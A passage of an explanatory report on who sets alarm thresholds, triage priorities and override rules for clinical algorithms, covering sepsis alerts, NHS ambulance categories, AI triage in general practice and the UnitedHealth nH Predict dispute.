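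The new version has not made the threshold any easier to choose. To compare the four health systems, the researchers found the score at which the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases in each. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one recommended range is unlikely to suit both. A shared target of 60% is not a shared value judgement either, because the number of false alarms per true case still differs. At that target, there were about seven at Michigan, where 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, and about three at Oregon Health & Science University, where 26% did. Staff would also have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following twelve hours.

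### Matching an older score

A hospital that already has an alarm can set a new one to behave like it. Most English hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which a nurse can add up on paper from breathing rate, blood pressure and other basic observations. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency response. The designers of NEWS2 relied on expert opinion, so a hospital that matches a new alarm to it adopts those experts' judgement about false alarms, whether or not that judgement suits the ward.

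*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical survival model from a hospital trust in Wigan, in north-west England, of the same general type as those behind the liver score. The team found that a threshold of about 20 would perform much like a NEWS2 of 7, but rejected it because it would produce too many alerts. They chose 50 for an amber alert and 80 for a red one. The score isn't a probability, so the formula can't convert these thresholds into exchange rates between false alarms and missed patients, but the live results can give a rough idea.

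Between November 2024 and January 2025, 60% of red alerts were correct, and they caught 14% of deteriorations. For NEWS2 at 7, 16% of alerts were correct, and they caught 38% of deteriorations. For every 100 deteriorations, the red alert would catch 14 and produce about 9 false alarms, while NEWS2 would catch 38 and produce about 200. The 24 extra cases NEWS2 catches come with about 190 extra false alarms, or about eight per case. A hospital that replaced NEWS2 with the red alert would in effect be judging that catching one more deterioration is worth fewer than eight false alarms.

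At Wigan, Joshi and colleagues intend the new alerts to work alongside NEWS2, which still catches patients whom the red alert misses. The value judgement behind the choice of 50 and 80 was their own, and they state openly that they preferred fewer, more reliable alerts, even if the model then caught fewer patients. Over the longer period to September 2025, only 39% of red alerts were correct, so the same threshold now produces more false alarms per true case than it did when they chose it.

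### Agreeing an alarm budget

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that the staff who will receive the alerts agree on an alarm budget before anyone trains the model. The budget would set how many alerts they can accept and how many of those must be useful. The developers would then build the model that catches the most patients within that budget. The proposal is for a new kind of alarm, which would flag patients whose written notes sound either more or less reassuring than their measurements. No hospital has yet tested it.

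Their example is a 20-bed intensive care unit where software recalculates each patient's score six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, the unit gets six alerts a day, and if only 20% of those are useful, about five of the six waste someone's time. If the staff will instead accept only two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger one. Suppose they also want at least one in three alerts to be useful. If no model can meet both conditions, the unit should not install one. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that the numbers are only illustrations, and that a real alert budget should depend on staffing, how disruptive the alerts are, and what happens to a patient whom the alarm misses.

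An alert budget limits the number of alerts but not the number of missed patients, so the missed patients are easy to overlook. If a unit gets two alerts a day and one in three is useful, the alarm catches two deteriorating patients every three days. That is two-thirds of them if one patient a day deteriorates, but fewer than a quarter if three do, and the unit is within its budget either way. Staff can't weigh the trade-off unless they see the expected number of missed patients as well as the number of alerts.

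Kaiser came closest to doing this in practice. It set up a "workload and threshold" group to decide how sensitive the alarm should be and what that would mean for clinicians' workload. The checklist for launching the alarm in a hospital required approval from an executive committee and a decision on how many alerts a day were acceptable. For two weeks before the launch, programmers phoned selected doctors about each alert so that the doctors could see what kind of patient would trigger it. Clinicians accepted the 8% threshold knowing that they would evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case. They may never have calculated r, which is 11.5 at that threshold, but they had considered nearly the same number as a workload.

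The acceptable number of false alarms still depends on who decides. Patients in Boone and colleagues' bowel-scan study tolerated far more false alarms than professionals did. Ward alarms differ because a nurse who leaves to answer one has less time for other patients. Even so, a limit on false alarms agreed only by staff may be stricter than their patients would want.

### Does capacity settle the question?

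A hospital manager might say that values are irrelevant to choosing the threshold. The ward's nurses can answer only a certain number of alarms, so the threshold has to be set to produce that number.

The manager is right that capacity sets a limit. Suppose the invented ward alarm, set at 10% as before, produces thirty pages a night, but the nurses can answer only twenty. The hospital raises the threshold to 15%, which cuts the pages to twenty and lowers the implied r from 9 to about 5.7, although nobody there has decided that catching a patient matters less. In cases like this, r reflects the hospital's capacity, and it would be unfair to read 5.7 as the number of false alarms the hospital believes a missed patient is worth.

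But patients with a risk between 10% and 15% now go without visits that the hospital considers worthwhile, even though it could pay for another nurse. Whoever sets the staffing budget now makes the value judgement, rather than whoever sets the threshold, and that person may never have heard of the alarm.

Capacity also cannot determine the threshold when staff could handle more alerts than they would receive. At a threshold of 0.72, the MedROAD system would have sent 0.06 grouped alerts per patient per day, or about one a day for a unit of 20 beds. Almost any intensive care unit could answer more than that, but its limit does not determine how close to that limit it should go. The Wigan developers were in a similar position. Staff there were already responding to NEWS2 at a threshold of 7, so they could evidently handle a comparable number of alerts, but the developers wanted fewer.

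The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic tested the manager's argument on a large scale. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 throughout. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but the remaining patients were sicker, and daily alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at Michigan said they were getting far too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

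The nurses' limits explain why something had to change, but not why the hospital should turn the alarm off when it could have raised the threshold or sent the alerts to a different team. Pausing the alarm may have been the best choice, since staff had designed their response around bacterial sepsis and many of these patients had a virus. But the hospital was still choosing to save the nurses' time at the risk of missing patients the alarm might have caught.

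Kaiser's planners treated the alarm and its staffing as one decision. Their business case for extending the Advance Alert Monitor to 19 more hospitals included a request for money to staff a response team in each.

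## Who sets the order of urgency in medical triage?

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when staff cannot see them all at once. Moving one patient up the queue usually makes someone else wait longer. In England, committees of doctors and ambulance specialists set the order for emergency calls, and their records are detailed enough to trace one new rule back to a young man's death. It is much harder to find out who set the order in AI tools for general practice or in the symptom checkers that people use at home.

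### Two scripts and four categories

A person who dials 999 in England answers questions that a call handler reads from a screen. More than half of the country's 999 phone systems use the NHS Pathways software, according to NHS England (2026), and so does every NHS 111 service, the line for less urgent problems. The other 999 services use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which has been in use around the world since 1979. Both are scripts with fixed rules, not machine learning. A particular combination of answers leads to a particular response, without a numerical threshold like the ward alarm's.

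Whichever script it uses, an ambulance service must sort its calls into four categories. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) sets these response times:

| Category | Average response | Nine in ten calls within |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-threatening | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2. Emergency | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3. Urgent | No standard | 120 minutes |
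| 4. Less urgent | No standard | 180 minutes |

NHS England tested these categories in a trial before adopting them. Previously, about 45% of ambulance activity counted as "Red" and the rest had no national response time, so some elderly and frail patients waited a very long time. Partway through the trial, NHS England revised the categories with the approval of the ambulance services' medical directors and its own Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group (ECPAG) (NHS England, 2016). University researchers found that the new categories brought significant gains, and in March 2017 NHS England proposed them to its board for national use (NHS England, 2017).

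For MPDS, two bodies decide which symptoms belong in which category. An international academy of emergency dispatch reviews and updates the 36 protocols, as NHS England and NHS Improvement (2021) explained to a coroner. Each protocol ends in a code, and ECPAG assigns each code to a category in England. It puts the most serious codes, called ECHO, in Category 1 and the next group, DELTA, in Category 2.

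Wales uses the same software with its own table of priorities. A Welsh committee regularly reviews England's table and decides whether to match it (NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee, 2022). One review found that a call about continuous or multiple seizures was Category 1 in England but only "AMBER1" in Wales, and recommended moving it up to "RED" (NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee). Until then, callers in England and Wales could give identical answers and get different priority, because the committees, not the software, set the order of urgency.

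ECPAG checks that the two scripts treat similar patients alike, while a group of doctors from the medical royal colleges oversees the safety of NHS Pathways' outcomes. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges hosts this group, and NHS England calls it independent. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* describes a similar body that once sat at one of the colleges. The current group's exact powers are unclear, and sources differ even on its name. NHS England calls it the National Clinical Assurance Group, while NHS Pathways (2026) calls it the National Clinical Advisory Group. An assurance group might be able to block a change that an advisory group could only object to.

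### A death and a new rule

Ambulance services and other users can ask for changes to NHS Pathways. Its staff log these requests, along with serious incidents, near misses and referrals to a coroner, and grade each by priority, according to NHS Pathways' *Clinical safety and governance*. NHS Digital's *Clinical enquiry log* lists the enquiries graded P1 or P2, and by July 2026 it had two entries for the year. In 2021, a weekly meeting of clinical safety officers and engineers also had to authorise each NHS Digital product before it went live (NHS Digital's *Making health tech safe for patients*).

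The best-documented change concerns asthma. Roman Barr, aged 22, had a severe asthma attack in Coventry on 14 December 2023. The ambulance service took three calls about him, put him in Category 2, and twice told his family that no ambulance would be available for several hours. They drove him to hospital. He had a cardiac arrest on the way and died soon after they arrived.

The rule that put Roman Barr in Category 2 dated from July 2020. It placed a person with asthma who was fighting for breath in Category 1 only if they also had an altered mental state, such as drowsiness, and what the script calls "a deathly colour". In *Roman Barr*, the coroner, Lee (2026), found that Barr's lips were bluish at the time of the first call. But his father did not understand the question about a deathly colour, and the call handler did not ask the plainer question of whether Barr's lips were blue or grey.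 Barr was of mixed ethnicity and had a darker skin tone, as his father told the call handler. Lee concluded that clearer wording would probably have put Barr in Category 1, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him.

West Midlands Ambulance Service asked for a simpler rule, in which confusion, agitation or drowsiness would be enough for Category 1 in someone with asthma who is fighting for breath. This would match the British Thoracic Society's definition of life-threatening asthma (Care Quality Commission (2026)). The doctors' group and national ambulance teams agreed to a change that went slightly further, as the table shows.

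| Person over five with asthma, fighting for breath, who is also | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confused, agitated or drowsy, and a deathly colour | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Confused, agitated or drowsy only | Category 2 | Category 1 |
| A deathly colour only | Category 2 | Category 1 |
| Neither | Category 2 | Category 2 |

The ambulance service says Barr would now be in Category 1. NHS England dates the change to June 2025, but NHS Pathways (2025) lists it in the software release of 22 September 2025, about 21 months after he died. The most likely explanation is that the committees agreed the change in June and call centres received it in September.

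The new rule changes the logic but keeps the question's wording, so an asthmatic patient who is fighting for breath but still alert reaches Category 1 only if the caller understands "a deathly colour". Lee reported that the people responsible for the script had rejected a recommendation to reword the question. NHS England told Lee that it had added guidance on darker skin to the question in November 2020 and to call handlers' training in September 2021. Both additions were already in place when Barr's father failed to understand the question, so they are weak grounds for keeping the wording.

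Lee could demand an answer but not a particular change. Organisations that receive such a report have 56 days to describe what they will do or explain why they will do nothing. NHS England's national medical director replied, so the public can question one senior person about decisions that committees made. The reply is informative about the new rule but less so about the old one. The director wrote that "it was agreed" that the old rule should require both signs, but did not say who agreed or why, and did not explain the refusal to reword the question.

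### The cost of moving someone up

NHS England (2026) decided against sending a Category 1 ambulance to every patient with any degree of cyanosis, the blue or grey colour that comes from a lack of oxygen. It argued that doing so would move up so many patients that the sickest might wait longer.

The argument is sound in principle, but whether it holds for a given symptom depends on how many patients with that symptom are in danger and how long the extra demand delays other patients. In an invented example, an ambulance service gets 100 calls a week about patients who look slightly blue and are now in Category 2, and five of the 100 are in immediate danger. Going by the national averages, moving all 100 to Category 1 would get help to those five 11 minutes sooner, a total gain of 55 minutes. Suppose the service already has 200 Category 1 calls a week, all from people in danger. If the extra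 demand delays each of those by 15 seconds, the total loss is 50 minutes and the change is just worthwhile. If it delays each by 20 seconds, the loss is about 67 minutes and the change does more harm than good. This calculation treats every minute as equally valuable, which is a value judgement, but an ambulance service could measure both quantities. NHS England gave the coroner no estimate of either, and its account of the asthma change has no estimate of how many more callers would reach Category 1.

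The gain also depends on how busy the service is. When the Care Quality Commission inspected West Midlands Ambulance Service in 2023, the average response to a Category 2 call took over 48 minutes. By March 2026 it took 19 minutes and 30 seconds. On the night Barr died, a Category 1 ambulance would have taken roughly ten minutes by Lee's estimate, whereas the alternative was a wait of several hours. On a night like that, a rule that wrongly leaves someone in Category 2 does far more harm than it would if ambulances met the official standards of 7 and 18 minutes.

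A coroner in Devon raised concerns with NHS England about the death of a small child, Theo Tuikubulau, in July 2022. The local 111 service used NHS Pathways and the 999 service used MPDS, and the same information about Theo led to Category 2 in one and Category 1 in the other. The coroner worried that this created a two-tier system (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau*). After a review, NHS England replied in March 2026 that neither script needed to change, since both would put a child like Theo in Category 1. The coroner asked how that could be true when the inquest had heard that both systems triaged him correctly and reached different answers.

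NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) gave the explanation in June. Theo had been drifting in and out of consciousness. Call handlers should record a child under five in that state as unconscious, and test calls confirmed that both scripts then lead to Category 1. NHS England promised to send this advice to all 111 and 999 services by the end of the month. The order of urgency therefore depended partly on how call handlers were told to record an answer, which someone comparing only the two sets of questions could easily miss.

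The same reply describes how the two scripts can still give the same child different priorities. If a caller tells an MPDS call handler that a fully conscious toddler is fighting for breath, the child goes into Category 1. NHS Pathways asks several more questions and may put the child in Category 2. Within MPDS, a caller who mentions at the start that a child is turning blue gets a Category 1 response, but one who mentions it only under later questioning may get a Category 2 response. There may be good clinical reasons for these differences.

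### Changes that save capacity

Changes to triage sometimes make a symptom less urgent because of a shortage of staff. In June 2026 NHS Pathways gave less urgent outcomes to people with no high temperature and a painless skin lump that had appeared within the past two weeks. It said openly that this was to "support demand within primary care". Few people would object to this for a new, painless lump.

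An earlier change is harder to judge. Until June 2025, a caller whose leg had suddenly turned cold, pale, blue or grey, and who was not breathless, got a Category 3 ambulance. NHS Pathways (2025) replaced the ambulance with an instruction to attend a treatment centre within an hour, as part of an effort to "safely reduce" Category 3 responses. The national standard allows up to two hours for most Category 3 calls, so a patient with a car may well see a doctor sooner under the new rule, though one who lives alone and cannot drive may not. NHS Pathways' release notes usually include the reason for a change, such as an internal review or user feedback, but they don't name whoever approved it.

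Local managers also have some control. Ambulance services now have a clinician phone certain Category 2 patients to check whether they need an ambulance. ECPAG, a national committee, chose which calls are suitable, with help from national coding groups. But SECAmb (2025), the ambulance service for the south-east coast, told staff in training slides that it could turn the process off at any time, and that senior managers could agree to add other Category 2 calls when demand was high.

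### AI triage in general practice

Patients in England increasingly contact their general practice through online forms. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they submitted about 2.7 million forms in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Some of the systems that process these forms use AI. They may combine fixed questions with a machine-learning estimate of risk, then recommend anything from self-care to an emergency referral.

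There is little evidence about how safely they do this. Alamoudi and colleagues classify 22 studies of AI triage from an earlier review. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three were about primary care but relied on written cases or interviews, so none tested AI triage on real patients in general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues also describe a machine-learning model in Iceland that improved the sorting of patients with respiratory symptoms before they visited a clinic. But they found that researchers almost never use prospective designs, such as randomised trials across practices, to study AI triage in general practice.

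The published results also show little about how anyone balanced under-triage (treating a patient as less urgent than they are) against over-triage (the reverse). Studies typically report an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 and often a sensitivity above 0.75. A sensitivity of 0.75 means the system under-triages a quarter of urgent patients. If 20 of every 1,000 online requests are urgent, it misses five. The developer could lower the threshold and miss only two, but more people with minor problems would then take up urgent appointments. The AUROC doesn't help to judge that choice, because it is the same whatever the threshold.

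Alamoudi and colleagues are most concerned that the errors may affect some groups more than others. Few studies report results separately by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation. They suggest setting a limit in advance, such as a gap in sensitivity of no more than 5% between groups, and reviewing the model if it exceeds the limit. This would be a clear improvement, but someone would have to justify the 5%. If it means five percentage points, a system could miss 10 of every 100 urgent patients in one group and 15 in another without triggering a review.

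In one study of 14 UK practices, staff and patients were willing to accept AI in online consultations if clinicians oversaw it, patients got timely replies and evaluation continued. Oversight can correct a bad ranking only if a clinician reads the requests at the bottom of the list in time to act on them. A practice that installs AI triage to save clinicians' reading time has to decide how much of that time to spend checking patients the software ranked as safe to wait.

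### Advice with no clinician in between

Symptom checkers give advice directly to the public, often with no clinician involved. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, systematic reviews from several countries have found that these tools vary widely in accuracy and often disagree with clinicians, particularly about people who have several illnesses or are not using their first language. A chatbot that answers health questions acts as a symptom checker whenever it advises someone to go to hospital or to wait.

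The company behind such a product decides how cautious it should be, but other people are affected when it is too cautious or not cautious enough. If it sends too many users to hospital, emergency departments have to see them, and if it sends too few, some users stay at home with a serious illness. An ambulance service that disliked the asthma rule knew where to complain and could read in a dated release note that the rule had changed. Hospitals and users can do the same with a chatbot only if its company publishes its rules for recommending urgent care and records when they change. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, expect the problem to grow as AI takes on whole tasks such as triage with little human review. They list unclear rules on escalation among the gaps in current governance.

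### A different decision-maker for each level of severity

In *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage*, Shahin and Masry (2026) propose a system that specifies who decides at each level of urgency. They designed it for Syria, which has 0.37 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, and two for nearly four million people in the north-west. Language models would screen people for signs of distress, sort them into four levels of severity and recommend where each should go for help. Shahin and Masry have not built a prototype, and they have no collection of Syrian Arabic clinical conversations to test one on.

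| Severity | Who decides | Who is liable for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis or severe | A licensed clinician, before anyone acts | The clinician |
| Moderate | A trained community health worker, under a protocol that a clinician wrote | The health worker, under the partner organisation's protocol |
| Mild | Nobody in advance: the software sends self-help material, and a health worker checks a daily summary | The partner organisation that runs the service |

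The partner organisation would be liable if the software's recommendation was itself defective, for example because it missed a crisis. Shahin and Masry acknowledge that the scheme would bind no one until it was written into a contract. Even so, it is unusually specific. The scarcest experts would work where a mistake would be most dangerous, and a health worker would not have to answer alone for a fault in the software.

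The system's weak point is the initial sorting. If the software mistook a person in crisis for a mild case, that person would automatically receive self-help material, and a health worker might not notice until the daily summary. The cut-offs between levels therefore determine which human, if any, sees a patient in time. One cut-off is a score of 15 on a standard depression questionnaire, which indicates moderately severe depression, so a single point can affect the level the software assigns. Shahin and Masry take these cut-offs from established questionnaires and warn that they may not be valid when software infers the answers from a conversation. Their responsibility model specifies who decides about each patient, but not who may change a cut-off.

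Shahin and Masry expect each supervising clinician to receive 10 to 15 severe or crisis cases a day. If more than 20 were waiting, the software would automatically lower its threshold for accepting cases and warn the partner organisation of a capacity shortage. With so few specialists, this could happen often, and the organisation would need to decide beforehand which patients could safely wait.

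## When may a clinician overrule the system, and who decides?

An override rule is a design choice, just as a threshold is. A complete rule specifies who may depart from the output, on what grounds and with whose approval, what the clinician must record, and what happens to the clinician afterwards. The last part is easy to leave out of a written policy, but it can make the rest ineffective, because a nurse who may override an alert but expects a reprimand for doing so has little real discretion.

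The rule also has to specify whether the clinician may override the system's prediction, the action the hospital attaches to it, or both. When an alarm predicts sepsis, for example, the hospital may require a blood test or intravenous fluids. One nurse may think the alarm is unreliable for this kind of patient. Another may agree that the patient probably has sepsis but think fluids would be dangerous, or know that the patient has refused them. If the override form offers only "alert incorrect" as a reason, the hospital will not learn why the second nurse overrode the system.

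### Four common forms

| Form | What the clinician must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | Decide | Triage nurses in Shanghai |
| Required reason | Record why | Scan orders in an American emergency department |
| Second signature | Get another person's approval | Sepsis alerts, as one California nurse describes them |
| Emergency exception | Declare an emergency | A full bypass in an emergency medicine system |

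At nine Shanghai hospitals, triage nurses can overrule the system at their own discretion. A machine-learning system reads a patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends one of four levels of urgency, which the nurse can accept, question or override. Doctors don't routinely take part in that decision. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 of these nurses in the summer of 2025. Nurses who felt one standard deviation safer questioning the system or reporting concerns about it viewed it about 0.4 standard deviations more favourably on average, after allowing for the quality of the system's explanations and its fit with the work. The survey measured opinions at one moment, so it can't show whether the nurses' overrides were right. But it doesn't support the fear that freedom to disagree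 will turn staff against the software.

Requiring doctors to give a reason for an override takes more time but gives the hospital data to study. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies, one of which describes software that helps doctors order scans. The software alerts the doctor if a scan looks inappropriate and provides a structured way to document an override. The alerts took an average of 24 seconds each, so 100 of them would take 40 minutes of doctors' time. The hospital can count the recorded reasons, although a hurried doctor may pick the first one on the list.

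Requiring a second signature can prevent a mistake from reaching the patient, but it takes longer, and the person who signs may know the patient less well than the person who asks. An exception for emergencies avoids this delay. Saleem and colleagues describe an "emergency medical exception" that let clinicians bypass a system's recommendations completely. Many patients in an emergency department might qualify, so the exception's effect depends largely on how the hospital defines an emergency and whether anyone reviews the bypasses later. A hospital could also combine the two rules by requiring a doctor's approval in ordinary cases and waiving it when no doctor can come in time.

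### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Beebe said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, despite the risk of infection, and the test was negative.

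The hospital said instead that the protocol was a recommendation, that a nurse who strongly disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and that it would discipline a nurse only for an override "blatantly against standards of care". Both versions involve a doctor, so they differ mainly on whether the blood test was compulsory and what a nurse risked by refusing. An outsider can't tell which version was accurate, but if an experienced nurse believed the strict one, her patients were treated under it.

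Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused an instruction based on a sepsis alert. The system had flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

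Hart objected to the treatment, and the objection would have been just as good if the woman did have sepsis. The doctor's arrival was also luck, since nothing in the account suggests that a procedure summoned one when the nurse and charge nurse disagreed about the alert.

In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a nurses' union, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, about 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union has a stake in the subject, and the override figures cover only nurses who reported such choices, so they don't show how common each rule is across American hospitals.

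Some rules let staff reject an alert's conclusion but require them to evaluate it first. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, and estimated that about half are false. If this is the Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser's planners had accepted about ten false alarms for each true one, a much worse ratio. Mitchell may be counting differently, for instance by treating any patient who needed attention as a true alert. Mitchell objects that each visit takes a nurse away from patients whom staff already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said that decisions remain with its care teams.

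### Reasons and authority

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Without that understanding, a nurse can only guess which alerts to reject, even with the authority to reject them. A nurse who lacks the authority has to carry out a mistake even after recognising it. By her own account, Beebe had neither: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." Gaube and colleagues consider it the most serious failure when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which is how someone ends up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

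It is less obvious what kind of understanding a nurse needs. A doctor using a short statistical score can redo the arithmetic, notice that the patient doesn't fit its assumptions, and justify departing from it. Saleem and colleagues explain why machine-learning models don't allow this. The usual explanation tools show which inputs raised or lowered a prediction but not how the model connects them, and two tools can give different answers about the same model. A plausible explanation may also make a clinician more confident in a wrong prediction. In a project across 12 Australian emergency departments, less experienced clinicians found a model's outputs harder to interpret. These clinicians most need help, but they may get the least from a display designed for experts.

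Beebe suspected that the system mishandled leukaemia. A plain statement of its limits might have helped her more than a chart of the inputs behind one alert. She could have learned whether the developers had tested the system on leukaemia patients and how often it was wrong about them.

Hart's case suggests that the demand for reasons can go too far. He did not need to know anything about the algorithm to see the catheter. When clinicians have direct evidence that an action the system recommends would harm the patient, they mainly need the authority to overrule it. Access to the system's reasons matters more when they doubt the output only because it looks odd.

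When a nurse overrides the system, even with good reasons and full authority, she corrects one output and leaves the design unchanged. If the alarm misfires for every leukaemia patient, the nurses on that ward will override it again and again. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, in which someone stops or changes a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews many cases and redesigns or retrains the system. Real-time oversight can inform systemic oversight only if someone reads the override log and can act on it.

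### An insurer's predicted length of stay

The best-documented dispute about pressure to follow a prediction involves the insurer UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital, including stays in skilled nursing facilities, for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care they will need. Plaintiffs in a class action call the tool artificial intelligence, while UnitedHealth calls it a data-driven care support tool. A judge declined to make the company hand over the source code, which might have shown whether the tool uses machine learning.

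The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide coverage, and that employees had to follow its "rigid criteria" or risk losing their jobs. At that stage the judge had to assume the factual allegations were true, so the opinion doesn't establish any of them. He found that federal law displaced five of the seven claims. The two that survived concern the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

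A UnitedHealth spokesperson said in a 2023 statement, reprinted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), that nH Predict guides care planning and does not determine coverage. Under the formal rule described in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a service qualifies, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and decides.

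As written, this rule is generous to patients. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs more days than the tool predicted can approve them alone, but nobody can refuse days without a doctor's signature.

A performance target could cancel out that generosity even if the rule stayed the same. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the industry, cites reporting by the news site STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. According to that reporting, the company's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could still extend one stay, but only by shortening others.

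| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it; the court has left it open |
| Staff had to follow the tool or risk dismissal | Plaintiffs | An allegation, with no finding |
| Stays had to be within 1% of the prediction | STAT, as Potter reports | Press reporting, with no finding |
| Only a physician can deny care | UnitedHealth | The company's own evidence, which no trial has tested |
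| Denials more than doubled after 2019 | A Senate investigation | The court cited it when ordering disclosure |

The software may have contributed to the rise in denials, but its effect can't be separated from that of other changes. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's whole review service in July 2019, the same month as nH Predict, so new reviewers and procedures arrived with the tool.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much of the evidence that would settle the matter. The company must identify the people who designed and approved nH Predict and the members of its internal AI review board, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). It must also produce performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records, back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who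 make recommendations about this kind of care. Those records bear directly on the last part of an override rule, which is what happens to the person who overrules the system. The material will not be publicly available, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

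### What an override rate leaves out

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that the system is bad or that the staff are stubborn.

Two hypothetical wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts, ten of them for patients who have sepsis, and nurses on each ward override 60. On the first ward, none of those 60 patients has sepsis, so the nurses have spared them needless tests and missed nobody. On the second, the 60 include six of the ten patients with sepsis, as many as the nurses would have missed on average by choosing at random. The override rate is 60% on both wards, so it doesn't show whether the nurses overrode the right alerts. Nurses who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 90, and a ward with no overrides may have nurses who are afraid to disagree with the system.

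For the same reason, a nurse who correctly dismisses one alert has not proved much. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions Epic's system made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, 8% of the flagged patients had it. A nurse who dismissed all of those alerts would have been right about 92% of the flagged patients but would have missed every one who had sepsis.

Doctors using the scan-ordering system changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders because of an alert's suggestion. We can't tell from this figure whether the alerts gave poor advice or doctors ignored good advice. The total also includes orders that never triggered an alert, so 0.1% isn't the share of alerts that doctors followed.

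Appeals against insurers do involve someone judging individual cases, but only those that patients bring. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least about 10% of all refusals were wrong. The figure would be about 98% if every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong. The true figure probably isn't near the top of that range, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is based on an even smaller share of cases. It comes from the lawsuit's figure for successful appeals, and by the plaintiffs' account only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

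Outcomes don't settle the question either. If a nurse follows a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have had sepsis. In a fair test, independent clinicians would review a sample of accepted and overridden alerts, using only what staff knew at the time. The cases of Beebe and Hart can't replace such a review, because journalists rarely hear about overrides that went wrong unnoticed. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. They cite research in which people failed to spot inaccurate outputs, and research in which human oversight introduced new errors and biases.

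### How good do overrides have to be?

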